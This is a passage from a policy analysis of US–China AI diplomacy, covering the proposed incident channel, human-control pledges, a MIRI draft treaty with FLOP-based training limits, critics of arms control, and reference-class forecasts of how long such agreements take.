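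The American working paper of 1962 avoided this problem by not listing the occasions for using the Hotline. Negotiators could do the same now and have a working link fairly soon, but neither government would have to send anything. Godek and Elmgren instead propose a standing dialogue to write definitions, agree on notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. That would be more useful than a link alone but would take longer to agree. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is therefore unclear which version the two governments are building.

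### Human involvement: a rule nobody can watch

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the natural precedent for a rule about how armed forces use AI, since both concern conduct and not the size of forces. But a captain could see whether a Soviet ship had cut across his bow, while he could not have seen whether a human or a computer had chosen its course. A military attacked by a drone usually cannot tell who or what approved the attack, and the record of the decision is in the attacker's software.

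For that reason, the commitment that Bessent described in November is closer to the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991. It has no known signed text and no verification, and each government can decide for itself what the commitment requires. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in the same way. They argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an agreement can be reached very quickly because neither side has to persuade the other to change its policy.

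McGuire doubts that the 2024 statement can be extended. Before the May 2026 summit, he wrote that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Bessent's account suggests that he was too pessimistic about what the presidents would say. According to AsiaOne, Bessent insisted that competition in AI had "nothing to do with" the commitment to human involvement. But McGuire was writing about giving up an advantage, and requiring a human somewhere in a major military operation gives up very little. Requiring a person to approve each target would be a real test of his claim, since it would slow weapons that both militaries want to be fast.

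The 1991 comparison is also weak because a software update could remove the human from a weapon's decisions without visibly changing the weapon. By contrast, governments could at least roughly count the missiles and ships that Bush and Gorbachev withdrew, and the withdrawals were hard to reverse overnight.

### A verified limit on training

The most detailed draft of a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict training according to the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform while producing a model:

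- above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need approval and monitoring
- below 10²², it would be unrestricted

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. The coalition would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations.

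These thresholds are low. An H100-generation data-centre chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach the ban threshold in about 29 days, and ten would reach the monitoring threshold in the same time. Ten chips fit into two servers, which would be harder to detect than the missile silos limited by SALT I, which satellites could photograph.

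Scher and colleagues answer that few companies make advanced chips, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies would use sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers to search for existing chips, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites. Monitors would have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

The closest precedents for an AI limit are the two nuclear test treaties of the 1970s. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the yield of tests, which the other side could only estimate, and this helped to delay its entry into force for sixteen years. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty had to distinguish permitted uses of a nuclear device from forbidden ones, and took eighteen months to negotiate. An AI limit would raise both problems and would also have to cover private owners, so neither the Hotline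 nor the Moscow Treaty is a useful guide to how long it would take.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg doubt that any such limit could work. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. They also argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They cite smuggling cases and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.

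According to a note in the paper, an AI model largely wrote the section containing the inspection argument, from one author's ideas. The argument is still convincing about how people use a finished model, but Scher and colleagues do not propose to limit that use. It is less convincing about chips, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny chips to China, including "the chips already in the wild". If the United States could trace chips well enough to do that, it could also count many of them for an agreement. Otherwise, their own policy would have gaps too.

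### How far the governments should go

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical officials to compare methods regularly for handling specific dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each side would adopt a safety measure only because it found the measure useful, not in return for a concession, so a dispute over who owed what could not stop the exchange. Both would send senior officials together with experts, to avoid repeating the mismatched delegations of the 2024 Geneva talks. The proposal is realistic about how little the two sides trust each other, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* also recommends starting with easy information sharing and building up. The risk is that officials will share methods for years without moving to anything harder.

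*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, supports dialogue but warns against formal commitments. It bases its case on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building a huge weapons programme. Compliance with an AI limit would also be hard to check, so the honest party could again end up worse off.

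That is a good argument against unverified limits but a weak one against signing any agreement, because R Street's own example of useful communication, the Moscow–Washington Hotline, was set up by a signed and binding memorandum. R Street objects mainly to constraints on American developers, and a signed agreement on a communication link would impose none.

McGuire thinks a serious agreement is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up with the United States. He estimates that China is about eight months behind. He would talk to Beijing about safety but tighten export controls until the gap grew to eighteen months or two years. China would then have more to fear from unrestricted American AI and more reason to accept limits on both countries. Unlike most proposals for a limit, this one at least explains why Beijing might change its mind.

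The Soviet and Russian record only partly supports McGuire. Russia accepted largely American terms in 2002, when it was much weaker, but that treaty had no inspections of its own. Khrushchev had refused inspectors partly to hide Soviet weakness. If China fell further behind, it might therefore want an agreement more but be less willing to open its data centres. Without inspections, McGuire's worry about cheating would remain.

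The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September talks to go beyond a "red phone". It also called for a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development when necessary, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement from the two presidents. It argued that the governments share an interest in these steps because neither benefits if a model escapes control. Of these steps, they had agreed only to the phone by late September, and only in principle. Earlier that month, Bessent had ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

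Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for the US and China to halt AI development because of the danger. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, far above the risk governments tolerate in nuclear power. If the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months, so the two countries would have to stop together. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and that a halt would give up the American lead. They want a text ready in case leaders change their minds, as the Western draft of 1962 was ready when Khrushchev changed his.

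People on both sides support starting small. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that nothing can replace direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". Neither Xiao nor Sullivan shows that modest talks lead to limits, and the 1972 naval agreement never led to any.

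### An estimate of four years

A forecast from 2023 used past agreements to estimate how long a verified US–China limit on training would take. It assumed an agreement that banned risky training runs and relied on monitoring through chips and on-site inspection. The answer was about four years to a signed text, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. The forecast began with a weighted average of five reference classes:

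| Past cases | Weight | Mean time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms agreements | 10% | 3.4 years | Formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
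| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The average is 4.5 years. The forecaster shortened it mainly because frightened leaders would hurry, but also allowed for AI being harder to verify than most of the weapons in these classes.

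The average combines figures that measure time in three different ways, and it falls sharply, to 3.3 years, without the safeguards agreements. The classes also overlap because SALT I appears in two of them, so they provide less independent evidence than five separate groups would.

The estimate's starting point matters more than its four-year average, which is far too optimistic on its own. The four years begin only when policymakers and the public in both countries are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures are possible. Even then, and with determined lobbying, the forecaster gave only a 40 percent chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously enough to succeed eventually. If half of those negotiations finished within four years, the chance of a signed limit by then would be about 20 percent.

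None of the five classes consists of narrow bilateral agreements, so the estimate says almost nothing about the incident channel.

### A worked forecast for the channel

The calculation below illustrates the method, but it has too few inputs for its result to be reliable. The question is whether the United States and China will agree on a common text for the incident channel by 20 September 2027, one year after Bessent and He discussed it in New York.

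The fuller list has sixteen attempts. Eleven remain after excluding the 1991 initiatives, which involved no talks, and the four minor successes, for which the opening dates of talks are uncertain. In five of the eleven (45 percent), the governments agreed on a text within a year of opening talks: the Hotline, the test ban, the naval agreement, the Moscow Treaty and the threshold treaty. The temporary warning centre counts as a miss because it took slightly more than a year from its first announcement.

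The rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 6/13, or 46 percent. The correction barely changes a share near one half, but it keeps the estimate for four successes out of four below 100 percent. A standard 95 percent interval around 5/11 runs from about 21 to 72 percent.

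The choice of cases and clock changes the answer a great deal:

| Cases | Test | Result | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreements that involved talks | Text within a year of opening talks | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| All five main agreements | Agreement within a year of the first proposal | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Eleven talks from the fuller list | Text within a year of opening talks | 5 of 11 | 46% |
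| The same eleven | Working within a year of opening talks | 3 of 11 | 31% |
| Eleven plus the minor successes, if all four were quick | Text within a year of opening talks | 9 of 15 | 59% |
| Eleven plus the minor successes, if all four were slow | Text within a year of opening talks | 5 of 15 | 35% |
| US–China agreements, 1998 to 2015 | Agreement within a year of the announcement or other starting point | 4 of 5 | 71% |

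The US–China figure is probably too high because that list contains no failures.

By 5 December 2026, 76 days after the New York meeting, the channel had produced no known common text. The entire Hotline negotiation took that long. The Hotline, test ban and threshold treaty talks had all reached agreement by that stage, so they are no longer good comparisons. Two of the other eight talks produced a text within the year, which gives an adjusted share of 3/10, or 30 percent. Excluding talks that had reached agreement by then also removes the cyber pledge from the US–China list, leaving three successes out of four, or 67 percent after adjustment.

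Giving the longer list twice the weight of the US–China list produces 42 percent, and equal weights produce 48 percent. The details of this case probably justify a slightly higher estimate. The presidents have already publicly endorsed the channel and expect to meet again in December, and the channel requires little of either side. The missing definition and the dispute over chips make success less likely. A reasonable estimate is about 50 percent for a common text by the deadline and about a third for a channel that is known to be working by then.

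Even these figures depend on what counts as the start and the finish. If the relevant talks began in Geneva in May 2024, the one-year mark passed in May 2025 without an agreement through that channel. If matching announcements count as agreement, as they did for the 1991 initiatives, the two governments agreed within six days of the New York meeting.
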